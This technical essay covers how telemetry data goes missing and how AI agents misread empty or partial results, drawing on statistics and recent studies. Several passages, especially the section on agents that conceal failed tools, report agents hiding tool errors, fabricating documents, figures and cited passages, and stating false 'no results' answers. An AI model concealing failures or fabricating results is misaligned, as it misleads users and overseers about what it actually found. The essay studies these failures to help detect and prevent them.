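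Data are missing at random when the loss depends only on values recorded in the store. Despite the name, the loss can follow a strong pattern. Elastic warns that heavy traffic can fill its monitoring agent's outgoing queue faster than the queue empties, and the agent then drops data. The lost traces are missing at random if the gateway's request counter has recorded the traffic and, at any given traffic level, the agent is equally likely to drop traces of failed and successful requests.

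An analyst can correct for this kind of loss. Suppose 10,000 customers press "Pay" in a quiet hour, 1% of the requests fail, and every trace arrives. In a busy hour, another 10,000 press it, 10% of the requests fail, and the queue drops half of the traces. The trace database holds 15,000 traces with 600 failures, a rate of 4%. The true rate is 1,100 in 20,000, or 5.5%. Counting each trace from the busy hour twice gives the true rate.

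When a crash destroys the last log lines, they are missing not at random. For example, the line that would have read "out of memory" is missing because memory ran out. Giving the surviving lines more weight doesn't make up for the loss, because they come from ordinary minutes and don't resemble the lost ones. The gap may still be evidence of a crash, just as a missing report is when one is expected every minute.

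The formula for missing at random is shorthand and needs careful reading. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that Y_obs itself depends on R, since R determines which values count as observed. They also found that statisticians had used the term for two different conditions. Rubin's original condition concerns only the gaps that actually occurred, while a stricter version covers every gap that could have occurred. A logger that loses its last lines in a crash loses nothing on a day without crashes, so that day's log meets Rubin's condition, but the logger fails the stricter one. A team that wants to know how well it can detect future crashes from its logs needs the stricter condition, and a complete log from a day without crashes doesn't show that the logger meets it.

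### Why the records can't identify the mechanism

The records can show that loss is not completely random. If half the traces are missing in busy hours and none in quiet ones, the loss depends on load. It is much harder to show that loss depends only on load and not also on what the missing traces contain.

Suppose the gateway counted 1,000 requests to checkout between 10:04 and 10:05. The store has traces for 600 of them, and six of those are failures. Here are two possible explanations:

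- A full queue dropped 400 traces regardless of their outcome. About 1% of those requests failed, as in the recorded traces, so there were about ten failures in all.
- The queue worked, but checkout crashed with 400 requests in progress. All 400 failed and left no trace, so there were 406 failures in all.

The traces are missing at random in the first case and missing not at random in the second, but both explanations predict the same 594 successes, six failures and 400 gaps. The likelihood ratio in the odds formula is therefore 1, so the records do not favour either explanation.

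This is an instance of a general result, which Mathur, Zhang and colleagues state in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (2026). If there was some chance of recording all the values, whatever they truly were, and some technical conditions hold, then exactly one missing-at-random explanation fits any pattern of observed data. An agent therefore cannot refute missing at random by studying the records more closely. *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021) states the practical consequence, that nobody can determine from a dataset whether its values are missing at random. A crash that destroys its own record violates the narrower assumption that a value does not cause its own loss. That assumption is also untestable in many cases, according to *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022).

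The agent therefore needs information from outside the incomplete records. An engineer may know that the queue was too large to fill at that traffic level, which counts against the first explanation. The gateway may have logged its response to each of the 400 requests with missing traces, which would show how many failed. Without such information, the agent can say only that between 6 and 406 of the 1,000 requests failed. This range is wide because 40% of the traces are missing and it assumes nothing about how they were lost.

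### What a 1% sample misses

When traces go missing completely at random, the chance of missing a fault is easy to calculate. If the gateway keeps 1% of traces, each failing request has a 99% chance of leaving no trace. For 200 independent requests, the chance that all of them leave none is

```
0.99^200 ≈ 0.13
```

or about 13%. For 20 failing requests it is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The detection probability is therefore about 87% for the larger fault and 18% for the smaller one. If the chance of such a fault was 20% beforehand, finding no failed traces lowers it to about 3% for the larger fault but only to 17% for the smaller one.

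OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* advises that in high-volume systems a sample of 1% or less can represent the other 99% very accurately. This is true for common events. If 2% of a million requests fail, the failure rate in a 1% sample will usually be between about 1.7% and 2.3%. But an agent investigating complaints from a few customers is looking for a rare event, which the same sample will probably miss.

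The calculation also assumes that the gateway samples each failing request independently. The usual method keeps or drops whole traces. If a nightly job makes 200 failing calls within a single trace, those calls are kept or dropped together, and the chance of missing all of them is 99%, not 13%.

The rule of three turns the calculation around and gives an upper limit on the failure rate when the sample has no failures. If n randomly chosen requests include no failures, then the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to about 3/n. The upper end is the rate p at which a sample without failures would have a 5% chance:

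```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n
```

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

If checkout handled 100,000 requests and the telemetry store has a random 1% of them, the sample size n is 1,000. If none of those failed, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, or 300 of the 100,000 requests. An engineer might be satisfied with a failure rate below 0.3%, but the agent still can't report that nobody's payment failed.

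### When the rule of three fails

The rule requires that failing requests be as likely to enter the sample as successful ones. Let s be the chance that the store holds the trace of a successful request, and f the chance that it holds the trace of a failing one. Then

```
odds of failure among all requests = odds among stored traces × s/f
```

If failing and successful requests are equally likely to leave a trace, 1,000 traces without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3%. If failing requests are one-tenth as likely to leave a trace, the limit rises to about 2.9%, and if they are one-hundredth as likely, to about 23%. If failing requests hang and never finish their spans, they leave no traces, and the data put no upper limit on the failure rate. The agent could then collect a million traces without a failure while half of the customers were unable to pay.

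The same limit applies to drug trials that report no side effects. The rule of three uses only the number of patients, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, tells reviewers to also ask how long the researchers studied the patients and how thoroughly they looked for side effects.

A large store doesn't solve the problem. Basiri and Brunsdon (2022), in *Missing data as data*, give a formula for how many randomly chosen cases a biased collection is worth when estimating an average:

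```
effective sample size ≈ (share recorded / share missing) × 1/ρ²
```

Here ρ is the correlation between being recorded and the value of interest, such as whether the request failed. Suppose 10,000 of a million requests fail, and the store holds half a million traces, including only 2,500 of the failures. The correlation is only about −0.05, but it reduces the effective sample size to about 400. The stored traces give a failure rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 1%, and an error of half a percentage point is typical of a random sample of 400.

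Basiri and Brunsdon also discuss counts of zero. If an insurance company's records show no burglaries in a neighbourhood, perhaps there were none, or perhaps the residents had no insurance. They suggest a statistical model, the zero-inflated Poisson, that allows for both:

```
P(count = 0) = π + (1 − π) × e^(−λ)
```

π is the chance that events go uncounted altogether, and λ is the average count when they don't. For telemetry, imagine a large set of similar services that each log an average of three errors an hour, with 10% of them not connected to the store. The chance of a zero is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 14.5%, and roughly two-thirds of the zeros come from services that aren't connected. The model is only a partial remedy, as Basiri and Brunsdon acknowledge. It needs a good estimate of π, and an engineer can usually get a better answer by checking which services are connected.

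### Sampling after the request ends

The calculations for a 1% sample are based on head sampling, in which the system decides whether to keep a trace when the request starts. Nobody knows yet whether the request will fail, so head sampling alone can't guarantee that the system keeps every failed trace. In tail sampling, a program holds the spans until the request ends and then decides. A common rule is to keep every trace that contains an error and a small share of the rest.

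A sampling rule that drops 99% of successful traces and no failed ones, for example, makes loss depend on the outcome, so the missing traces are missing not at random. If 200 of 10,000 requests fail, the store holds 200 failures and about 98 successes. An agent that treated these as a representative sample would report a failure rate of 67% when the true rate is 2%. Because the agent can look up the rule, it can correct the figure by counting each success a hundred times.

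Whether a missing trace is evidence depends on the sampling rule. Suppose a customer complains about a payment, and the agent has the request's identifier but finds no trace of it in the store. If the gateway kept a random 1% of requests, the trace would be missing 99% of the time whether the payment failed or succeeded, so its absence is no evidence either way. If the rule was to keep every error and 1% of successful requests, a failed request would have left a trace, so the missing trace is strong evidence that checkout handled the request without an error. If 5% of error traces are lost before they reach the sampler, the likelihood ratio of failure to success is 0.05/0.99, which lowers a 50% chance of failure to about 5%.

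Whether silence is informative depends on whether the agent knows how the loss of events relates to the outcome. Knowing only that events are "missing not at random" isn't enough. The agent usually doesn't know this relationship when a crash causes the loss, but a sampling rule is written down in a configuration file.

The sampling rule in the file still may not describe what happened. It misses failures that the code never marked as errors, such as a charge at the wrong price. A request that hangs may leave an incomplete trace with no error. OpenTelemetry also warns that a tail sampler may have to fall back on simpler methods if it can't keep up with the data. This could happen during an incident, when retries multiply the traffic. If the sampler falls back to keeping a random 1% of traces, the chance of missing all 20 of 20 failing requests rises from zero to 82%.

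Some systems save money by applying head sampling first and tail sampling to what remains. A tail-sampling rule to keep every error then covers only the errors that got through the first stage. If the first stage keeps 10% of requests, the chance of losing all 20 failures is 0.9^20, or about 12%, even when the tail sampler works perfectly. An agent needs to read the settings of both stages before it treats a missing error trace as proof of success.

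### Survivors and alerts

Selection effects can also mislead an agent that finds plenty of data. A common one is survivorship, where only machines still running supply data. Suppose a memory leak has brought four of the checkout service's twelve copies to 99% of their memory, while the other eight are at 60%. The average is 73%. When the four copies crash, they stop reporting, and the average drops to 60%. The chart appears to show a recovery, but the service has just lost a third of its capacity.

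Survivorship bias also distorts the history an agent might use to judge a warning. Suppose 100 machines each log a disk warning to their own disks, and 40 of those disks then fail, destroying the logs. A search of the remaining machines finds 60 warnings, each followed by normal operation. An agent could conclude that the warning is harmless, even though a disk failure followed it in 40% of cases. To find the true figure, the agent needs a list of the machines that existed before the failures.

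Uneven monitoring can have a similar effect. In their burglary example, Basiri and Brunsdon note that households too poor for insurance probably can't afford alarms either. Unprotected homes then appear in the data with no burglaries, which makes alarms look less useful than they are. Similarly, if a company tracks errors only on its most important services, the others will appear to have none, and an agent that compares the two groups may conclude that the untracked services are more reliable.

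Studying only incidents that raised an alert introduces another kind of selection. Suppose an alert goes off whenever there is network trouble or a checkout bug, and the two are unrelated. Out of 1,000 ten-minute periods, 100 have network trouble, 100 have the bug, and 10 have both. The bug is present in 10% of periods with network trouble and in 10% of periods without it.

The alert goes off in 190 periods. The bug is present in 10% of the 100 periods with network trouble and in all of the other 90, since nothing else could have set off the alert in those. An agent that has read only the incident reports will find that the bug is much rarer when the network is in trouble, and may infer that one prevents the other. The correlation is still useful for diagnosing an alert, because finding network trouble correctly lowers the probability of the bug from 53% to 10%. But 10% is the bug's ordinary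 frequency, so the agent hasn't ruled it out.

Statisticians call a variable like the alert a collider, because two causes lead into it. Colliders also complicate the advice to correct for missing data by using everything the store has recorded. Suppose the network trouble also destroys all traces from the periods it affects, so the agent can check for the bug in only 900 of the 1,000 periods. It finds the bug in 90 of them, or 10%, which is the true rate. It then tries to improve the estimate by treating periods with and without an alert separately. All 90 alert periods with traces have the bug, so the agent assumes that all 190 alert periods do. It finds no bug in the periods without an alert, so its new estimate is 190 in 1,000, or 19%, nearly twice the true rate.

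Mathur and colleagues show that this can happen even when the extra variable has no gaps of its own. In a Swedish health survey, they concluded that analysts should leave income out of the correction because including it weakened the estimated effects. They also show that if any set of recorded variables is enough for a correct estimate, then, with some technical exceptions, the fully recorded variables that causally affect the values of interest or their loss are enough. A complete record of network trouble would qualify, because the trouble destroys traces, but the alert would not, because it is only a result of the trouble and the bug. To choose the right variables, the agent has to know what causes what in the system, and it may not be able to learn that from the records alone either.

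## Failed queries that look like empty results

A record can reach the store intact and still be missed if the agent's query is wrong. If the query breaks the rules of the query language, the store returns an error. If it follows the rules but has the wrong service name or time range, the store usually reports success and returns nothing. Some services ignore the part of a request that they can't interpret and return rows for a different query from the one the agent sent.

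### A misspelled label in Prometheus

Prometheus stores each metric as a set of time series, and each series has labels such as `service="checkout-svc"` and `code="500"`. To count checkout's failed requests between 10:00 and 10:10, an agent could run this query at 10:10 in PromQL, the Prometheus query language:

```
sum(increase(http_requests_total{service="checkout", code=~"5.."}[10m]))
```

The braces select series by their labels, and `5..` matches any three-character code that starts with 5, which covers all the server errors. `[10m]` means the last ten minutes, and `increase` works out how much each counter grew in that time. But the shop labels its series `checkout-svc`, so nothing matches, and Prometheus returns

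```
{"status":"success","data":{"resultType":"vector","result":[]}}
```

If an agent leaves out a closing brace, Prometheus returns an error that gives the position of the mistake. It doesn't check for misspelled names, because any text is a legal label value and Prometheus keeps no list of the services that should exist. A query that misspells a service's name, the label `service` or the metric `http_requests_total` succeeds and returns an empty result.

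A correctly spelled query can also return an empty result. Many programs create the series for an error code only when that error first occurs, so a checkout service that has never failed has no error series. The agent gets the same empty result whether checkout is healthy or the query misspells the series name.

People who build dashboards often add `or vector(0)` to the end of a query so that the chart shows a zero instead of a gap. A query with a misspelled name then returns 0, which looks like a measurement. Negative filters can also hide a wrong name, because they return too much data instead of none. An agent that wants every service except checkout might write `service!="checkout"`. If no series has exactly that service name, the filter removes nothing and the result still includes checkout.

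The time range can be wrong in less obvious ways than a missed date. PromQL's `rate` function needs at least two measurements inside its window, so if Prometheus collects metrics once a minute and the agent asks for the rate over 30 seconds, the result is always empty, however many requests fail. An agent can also mislabel the time zone. If it labels Berlin time as UTC in summer, when Berlin is two hours ahead, it asks about a period two hours in the future, and Prometheus again returns a successful response with no data.

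### Filters that a service discards

A discarded filter can be harder for an agent to notice than an empty result, because the query can still return thousands of plausible rows. In the people-search service where `vice_president` found nobody, Li and colleagues also varied the filter for company size. They found 28,417 vice presidents when they wrote the range of 51 to 200 employees in the vendor's format, `51,200`. When they wrote it as `51-200`, the service reported success but ignored the filter, returning 160,884 vice presidents, exactly as many as with no size filter.

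Silent query failures seem to be common. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research services. For at least one wrong name, ten of the services returned the unfiltered count without a warning. The worst case was ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, which returned a count of 2,921,148 when the correct one was 4,225. Three services discarded a correctly named filter if its value contained a typing error, such as a bad date.

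Dates matter most for incident investigations. In one test, Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation that showed the wrong date format for iNaturalist, a site that collects wildlife sightings. The site ignored dates in that format and counted sightings from all periods. Seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) gave a wrong count in 97.1% of runs. A telemetry equivalent would be a query for ten minutes of errors that returns a whole day of them.

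A discarded filter can also lead an agent to miss a fault. Suppose an agent compares error counts across services, but the log search discards the filter for the service name. Every query then returns the same count, so a failing checkout service looks no worse than the rest.

### Why some bad queries fail loudly

A single response doesn't show whether a service applied a filter. Li and colleagues therefore compared three calls that differ only in one parameter:

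1. The base call leaves the parameter out. They ran it twice, to check that the results were stable.
2. The valid call adds a value that the service accepts.
3. The altered call replaces that value with one a language model might plausibly write, such as a synonym, a plural or a different date format.

They then compared the number of results and the first five rows.

| Response to the altered call | Verdict |
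|---|---|
| An error | Honest error |
| Same as the valid call | The service understood the value |
| Empty, when the valid call was not | Silent empty result |
| Same as the base call | The service discarded the filter |
| Anything else | The service reinterpreted the value |

The method works only if the valid value changes the result. Li and colleagues excluded 42 of the 135 parameters because they failed this condition. Some of these may have been filters that the service always discards, so the study probably undercounts silent failures. The researchers excluded another 22 because the service rejected the supposedly valid value.

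That left 71 parameters from 27 vendors of commercial data, and 219 altered calls. Li and colleagues divided the parameters by how the vendor had published their rules. Some rules were machine-checkable, meaning that the service's machine-readable description (its schema) contained a list of allowed values, a pattern or a numeric limit. Others appeared only in prose written for people. Excluding altered values that the services understood, bad values failed silently in 44 of 61 cases where the rule was only in prose, and in 0 of 111 where it was machine-checkable.

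The contrast is less surprising given that all the calls went through Monid, a gateway that checks each request against the schema before passing it to the vendor. Monid produced 110 of the 111 errors, and those requests never reached a vendor. The study therefore shows that a validator catches violations of a schema's rules and that vendors often let the remaining mistakes through. It provides little evidence on whether vendors with good schemas would reject bad values themselves. Li and colleagues disclose an affiliation with the organisation that runs Monid, and their result supports using such a gateway.

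They also found that schemas rarely contain such rules. Across 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public service descriptions, only 15.2% had any constraint that a program could check. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one rule appeared only in prose. A Prometheus label is an extreme case because its allowed values appear neither as a checkable constraint nor in prose.

Error messages also differ in how much they help an agent correct its request. Monid's rejections named the faulty parameter and listed its legal values, but the 14 rejections from vendors contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", so an agent would have to guess what to change.

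### What agents make of an empty result

Li and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary requests, such as finding engineers at US companies. The request needed a department filter, whose description gave one example, "executive", of the eighteen terms the service accepts. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term the service doesn't accept, and it returned zero rows with a success status. For two other filters whose descriptions listed every value, the models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts.

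Adding the list of accepted departments to the schema reduced failures from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89 with the same models. The effect is clear, but all 88 failures came from one filter at one vendor.

Agents could continue for up to four turns, and a separate model classified their final answers to show what a user would be told. Of 192 runs, 94 ended on a response with zero rows. The agent tried another value in 11 of these and never found one that worked. An agent looking for information security staff tried "security" and then "cybersecurity", but the accepted term was `it`. Another agent removed the filter and received 42.6 million rows.

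In 41% of the 94 runs, the final answer stated that there were no such people, and in 28% it did so without a hedge. One answer read "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In 12%, the model invented a figure. Most answers included a hedge, for example that the database might be incomplete. When a search used an accepted term and found real rows, the models did not state that there were no such people, so the empty results caused the false answers.

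These mistakes were easy to notice because US companies obviously employ engineers. Agents might do worse with telemetry, where zero errors from checkout is an ordinary result and wouldn't alert them to a mistake. But Prometheus can list a label's values, and the people-search service offered no such list. Li and colleagues tested commercial data services, not telemetry stores, so their percentages don't show which effect is larger.

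Their tests of two other vendors produced no silent empty results in 355 calls. One service accepted only standard language codes, and every model already knew to write `en` for English. This suggests that silent empty results are more likely when a query depends on vocabulary the model doesn't know. Telemetry contains both standard terms, such as the log level ERROR, which most models know, and names known only inside the company, such as `checkout-svc` for its checkout service.

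The other vendor sold cars and described its condition filter as "used or new". The filter also accepted an undocumented value, `cpo`, for certified pre-owned cars. All 23 calls for certified pre-owned cars passed `used` instead and got a page of plausible cars of the wrong kind. The three-call comparison can't detect this substitution, because the service applied the filter correctly. Adding the full list of accepted values to the schema prevented it. An agent makes a similar substitution when it looks for timeouts by filtering for errors, and it misses them if checkout logs timeouts as warnings.

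The same fix is possible for service names, but somebody has to keep the list current as teams add and rename services. A list built only from services currently sending records would leave out any that had crashed.

### Results that stop early

A query can also succeed but leave out the lines that matter. Loki, for example, returns at most 100 lines by default, starting with the newest. If a checkout service logs an error at 10:01 and then thousands of routine retry messages, an agent that requests its log from 10:00 to 10:10 gets 100 retry messages but not the original error. An agent that realises the result is incomplete can ask for the oldest lines first or search only for errors.

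*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) used a language model to read the source code of 418 lookup tools, including servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. About two in five of the protocol and toolkit tools that limit their results gave the agent no count, notice or other sign that more records existed.

Agents are more likely to give a wrong or unsupported answer when a tool returns misleading partial data than when it returns no data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) made a tool fail at the same point in each of 27 tasks and varied only what it returned. Four models stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after a valid but empty result and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. The difference between the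 last two figures could be due to chance. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars when the true total was 48,750.

In the wider set of tests, agents rarely questioned partial or malformed tool output. In 91% of runs with such output, they repeated the call at most once. Nothing in such output looks like an error, so most agents had no cue to check it again.

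Information can disappear at several points between a database and an agent. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited ToolUniverse, a collection of software that connects agents to scientific databases. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases across 15 of these databases. Of these failures, 52 arose in the database's API and 25 in the wrapper, the code that passes the agent's request to the API. Only a few arose because the agent misread a usable result.

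ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of medical studies, marks a study on its website with "No Results Posted" when nobody has submitted results. The wrapper returned only a success status and an empty list, so an agent couldn't tell whether results had never been submitted or had been lost on the way. In another case, the agent's own query caused the empty result. Asked for studies with "FDAAA 801 Violations", the agent searched for that whole phrase instead of the correct term, "FDAAA 801", and found nothing.

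Singh and colleagues chose databases whose documentation already suggested problems and wrote each test to reproduce a suspected one, so the total of 91 in 198 doesn't estimate how often tools fail. The audit is more useful for showing where failures occur. If most of them occur before the data reaches the agent, a better model can't recover the missing information from the response alone.

### Forbidden places that look empty

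*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes how refused access came to look like an empty result in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs on a Mac. Its backups to an external drive failed for 60 days. Wu tested and rejected six explanations, including the drive's format, file ownership and a loose connection.

The real cause was that macOS, by default, denies full disk access to jobs started by its scheduler, cron. The same rule blocked the diagnostic programs Wu was using. They returned no output, which the diagnosis software recorded as "normal/empty", so each blocked check looked like evidence that its part of the system was fine. The operating system's audit log finally showed the refusals.

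To fix this, Wu made the diagnostic programs save error messages separately from data and label each refusal as one, so an empty folder and a forbidden folder now produce different records. The change is small, but it has to happen where the program first receives the refusal, because later programs receive only the empty output.

In another failure in the same system, Wu wrote, tested and deployed a new daily analysis, but it never ran because nobody had added it to cron's schedule. A job that never starts logs no errors, so searching its log for them would have returned nothing, just as it would for a job that ran perfectly. One of the checks that should have caught the problem looked for only one of two possible warnings. Another reported success without confirming that cron had accepted the new schedule.

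Wu's remedy was a program that regularly compares the list of jobs that should run with cron's actual schedule. At first the program also corrected any differences, and a bug in this step created duplicate entries three times. Wu then limited the program to reporting differences.

The assistant also once went silent for 13 hours while every part of it worked as designed. After handling an alert, the agent wrote a note in `HEARTBEAT.md` that the task was complete, but the system reserved that filename for a special purpose. If the file contained any text, the model was instructed to reply with a fixed acknowledgement when nothing needed attention, and another program removed these acknowledgements before they reached the user. The user therefore received a blank reply to every message. The system now blocks the agent from writing to that file.

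Wu found that 67 of the system's automatic checks had been running no code for months because the program looked for the code in the wrong field. A check with no code can't fail, so all 67 counted as passes. Wu discovered the problem when a new check still passed after Wu had deliberately broken something to test it.

These cases come from 22 incidents in eight weeks on one system, so their frequencies may not apply elsewhere. Wu, who owns and operates the system, classified the incidents with an AI collaborator that also drafted the paper. No independent reviewers took part in the classification. The paper also covers only failures that somebody noticed, about 70% of them because a person reading the assistant's output thought it looked wrong. Failures that produced a believable empty result may still be undiscovered.

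### Agents that conceal a failed tool

When a tool does report its failure, the user learns of it only if the agent mentions it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave eleven models 200 tasks that the agents couldn't complete as asked. In one group, the agent had to answer a question from a file, but every tool for reading the file returned an error. The models answered without mentioning the errors in 62.5% of cases on average (range 27.5% to 97.5%). In another group, the agent had to download a document that didn't exist. In 45% of these cases, it wrote a false version and saved it under the requested name.

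The models tested are now old. GPT-5, one of the newer ones, never hid the failure in the task with the nonexistent document, but it did in 62.5% of the tasks with broken reading tools. "Deception" may also suggest more intent than the evidence supports, since the paper's definition requires only that the agent's report make the task look more successful than it was.

Many of the tasks demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed this demand for three of the models, the rate of hidden failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Root cause analysis often demands a fixed format too, because the agent must return a ranked list of components. If that list has no place for "I could not read checkout's logs", the agent may leave this out. Telling the same three models to report problems and not to guess also helped, but they still hid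 failures in 25% to 50% of cases.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) later found almost no concealment when the tool reported an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, they asked a model for values such as an account balance and made the tool return something unusable. With a typical business prompt, the model gave no dishonest answers when the response had the status "error". When the status was "ok" but the tool had blacked out the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest, meaning they either presented a value that the response didn't support or gave a false reason for withholding one. When the status was "ok" and the result was empty, the rate was 8.1%.

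Both studies found that agents often hide failures, but they differ on whether a clear error prevents this. Kaynar and colleagues got a result in between, with agents fabricating answers in about 15% of runs where the operating system refused permission. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Sethi and colleagues asked for a private value that the model could not work out, while many of the tasks in the older study had a fixed set of answers to choose from. Naming a faulty service from a list of 29 is more like choosing from a fixed set, so an explicit error message may not stop a root cause agent from hiding a failure.

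Sethi and colleagues also tested a simple remedy. They told the model to begin each answer with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, and the overall rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. However, they also told it to write FAILED for any empty result, which could only help in their test because every retrieval response was unusable. A search for checkout errors often correctly returns nothing, and an agent following this instruction would report a failed search whenever the service was healthy. The instruction would need a third status for searches that worked but found nothing, and the agent would need some way to know when to use it.

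Telling agents that a result was wrong did little on its own to stop them from reporting it in a study by Dip and colleagues, who used extra queries to test whether a service had applied its filters. Without any protection, the seven open-weight models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a fault. When the harness warned them that the result had failed the test, they still did so in 70.1%. Many mentioned the warning and gave the number anyway. Adding that they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced the rate to 18.2%, and having the harness withhold the number reduced it to 1.7%.

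Three newer models, all versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, also gave wrong counts in 59% to 89% of unprotected runs. When told to test the results themselves, they were wrong in under 5% of runs on average, but their accuracy on queries without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. Dip and colleagues suspect the models mostly refused to answer. Withholding only the results that failed the harness's test avoided this drop, and accuracy on fault-free queries was 98.1%.

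An agent may even report on a search that never took place. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes tests at the chipmaker Infineon of models that extract figures from technical documents for electronic components. One model gave the right values without opening a document, and invented the passages it cited for them. A setting meant to keep its answers in a standard format had accidentally prevented it from using tools. The model passed because the test compared only the final values. Ye and Lin discovered the problem when they read the log of its tool calls and found it empty.

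## How models read a fact that is not recorded

Suppose the shop has twelve services and an agent asks for the number of errors from each. The query is correct, but the table it returns has only eleven rows, with none for checkout. The agent has to notice that checkout is missing and then work out why. Checkout may have had no errors, or it may have stopped reporting. Researchers have tested these two steps separately, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

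### Noticing that something is missing

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 test cases used poems, sequences of numbers and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to software). The two versions together averaged 5,000 tokens, which is short for these models. A simple program could have found every missing line.

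The researchers graded answers by F1 score, which combines recall (the share of missing lines that the model found) with precision (the share of its listed lines that were missing). A model could get perfect recall by copying out the whole poem, but if ten of the poem's 100 lines were missing, its F1 score would be only 18%.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on pull requests. Models found extra lines much more easily than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems, three models scored nearly 99.5% at finding them, compared with between 30% and 74% on missing lines.

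Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to find relevant parts of its input. Each token supplies a key, and the model gives more weight to tokens whose keys match the current query. A deleted line has no tokens, so it has no key to match. To test this, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed a line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%.

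This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because a marker also shows the model where to look. The model then no longer has to compare two long texts line by line, which would help whatever caused the difficulty.

Later results also suggest that attention sets no fixed limit. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) describes a rerun of the test on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025:

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests |
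|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | 58.7% | 29.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, rerun | 98.6% | 100% | 23.4% or 44.7%, depending on the prompt |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored low on pull requests because it listed many lines that were not missing. It found more than 92% of the missing lines with either prompt, but it named 13 lines per document with the better prompt and 26 with the other, when about four were missing on average. The better prompt directed the model to the changed lines, the only ones the test removed.

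In the rerun's first attempt, long inputs caused many failures. The scores rose to these levels only after the researchers split the work into smaller batches and repeated those that failed a check. Still, the poems and number sequences that most models failed on in 2025 are no longer very difficult, and current models are newer than Claude Sonnet 4.

An engineer rarely has a complete record of what a log should have contained. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested a case closer to the engineer's. A model read the transcript of a medical consultation and judged a note about it. The transcript contained all the facts, but not in a form that the model could compare with the note line by line.

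Fox and colleagues tried eight ways of setting up the judge and compared its verdicts on correct notes and flawed copies of them. With ties counted as half, the judge rated the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Telling the judge to look for omissions or asking it eight times helped only a little. It did better when it listed the facts in the transcript first, then checked the note for each one. A program that ran these steps separately flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2% respectively, so it still missed most of the notes with omissions. The best of the original designs with a similar rate of false alarms caught 8.3%. The single prompt also had a budget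 for reasoning, which the original designs lacked, so listing the facts may not explain all of its improvement.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that reviewed lists of acceptable answers. When two answers were missing, the models recovered them only 10% to 15% of the time. They also suggested about one addition per list even when nothing was missing. More capable models were more willing to add answers but no better at finding the missing ones.

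An agent is more likely to notice that checkout is missing from the error table if it has a list of the twelve services and looks for each name. A short program can make that comparison more reliably than a model. Without a list, the agent has to think of checkout unprompted, which matters when the cause under investigation is an object that should exist but doesn't.

### Closed, open and local worlds

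Once the agent has noticed the gap, it needs a rule for interpreting it. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) defined the two basic rules. Under the open-world assumption, a fact is unknown if neither it nor its negation follows from the database. Under the closed-world assumption, a fact that does not follow from the database is false.

Reiter's example of a closed world is an airline's database. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, the flight doesn't serve that route. This rule lets the airline store only the routes it flies, which are far fewer than the ones it doesn't.

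Reiter also showed that the closed-world rule can produce contradictions. Suppose an incident database records that either checkout or payment failed, but not which. Neither failure can be proved from the database, so the rule treats both as false, which contradicts the record that one of them failed. This can't happen if the database holds only plain facts and if-then rules that each lead to a single fact.

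Most sources are complete for some kinds of fact and incomplete for others. Under a local closed-world assumption, an unrecorded fact is treated as false only if somebody has declared the source complete for that kind of fact. Any other unrecorded fact stays unknown. *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* traces formal versions of the idea to Motro in 1989 and Levy in 1996.

*Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) distinguishes between declaring the answer to a particular query complete and declaring part of a table complete. A local rule can use either, but the second can establish that the answers to many queries are complete. For example, if the error table is complete for checkout from 10:00 to 11:00, a search of that table for checkout's errors between 10:00 and 10:10 also has a complete answer.

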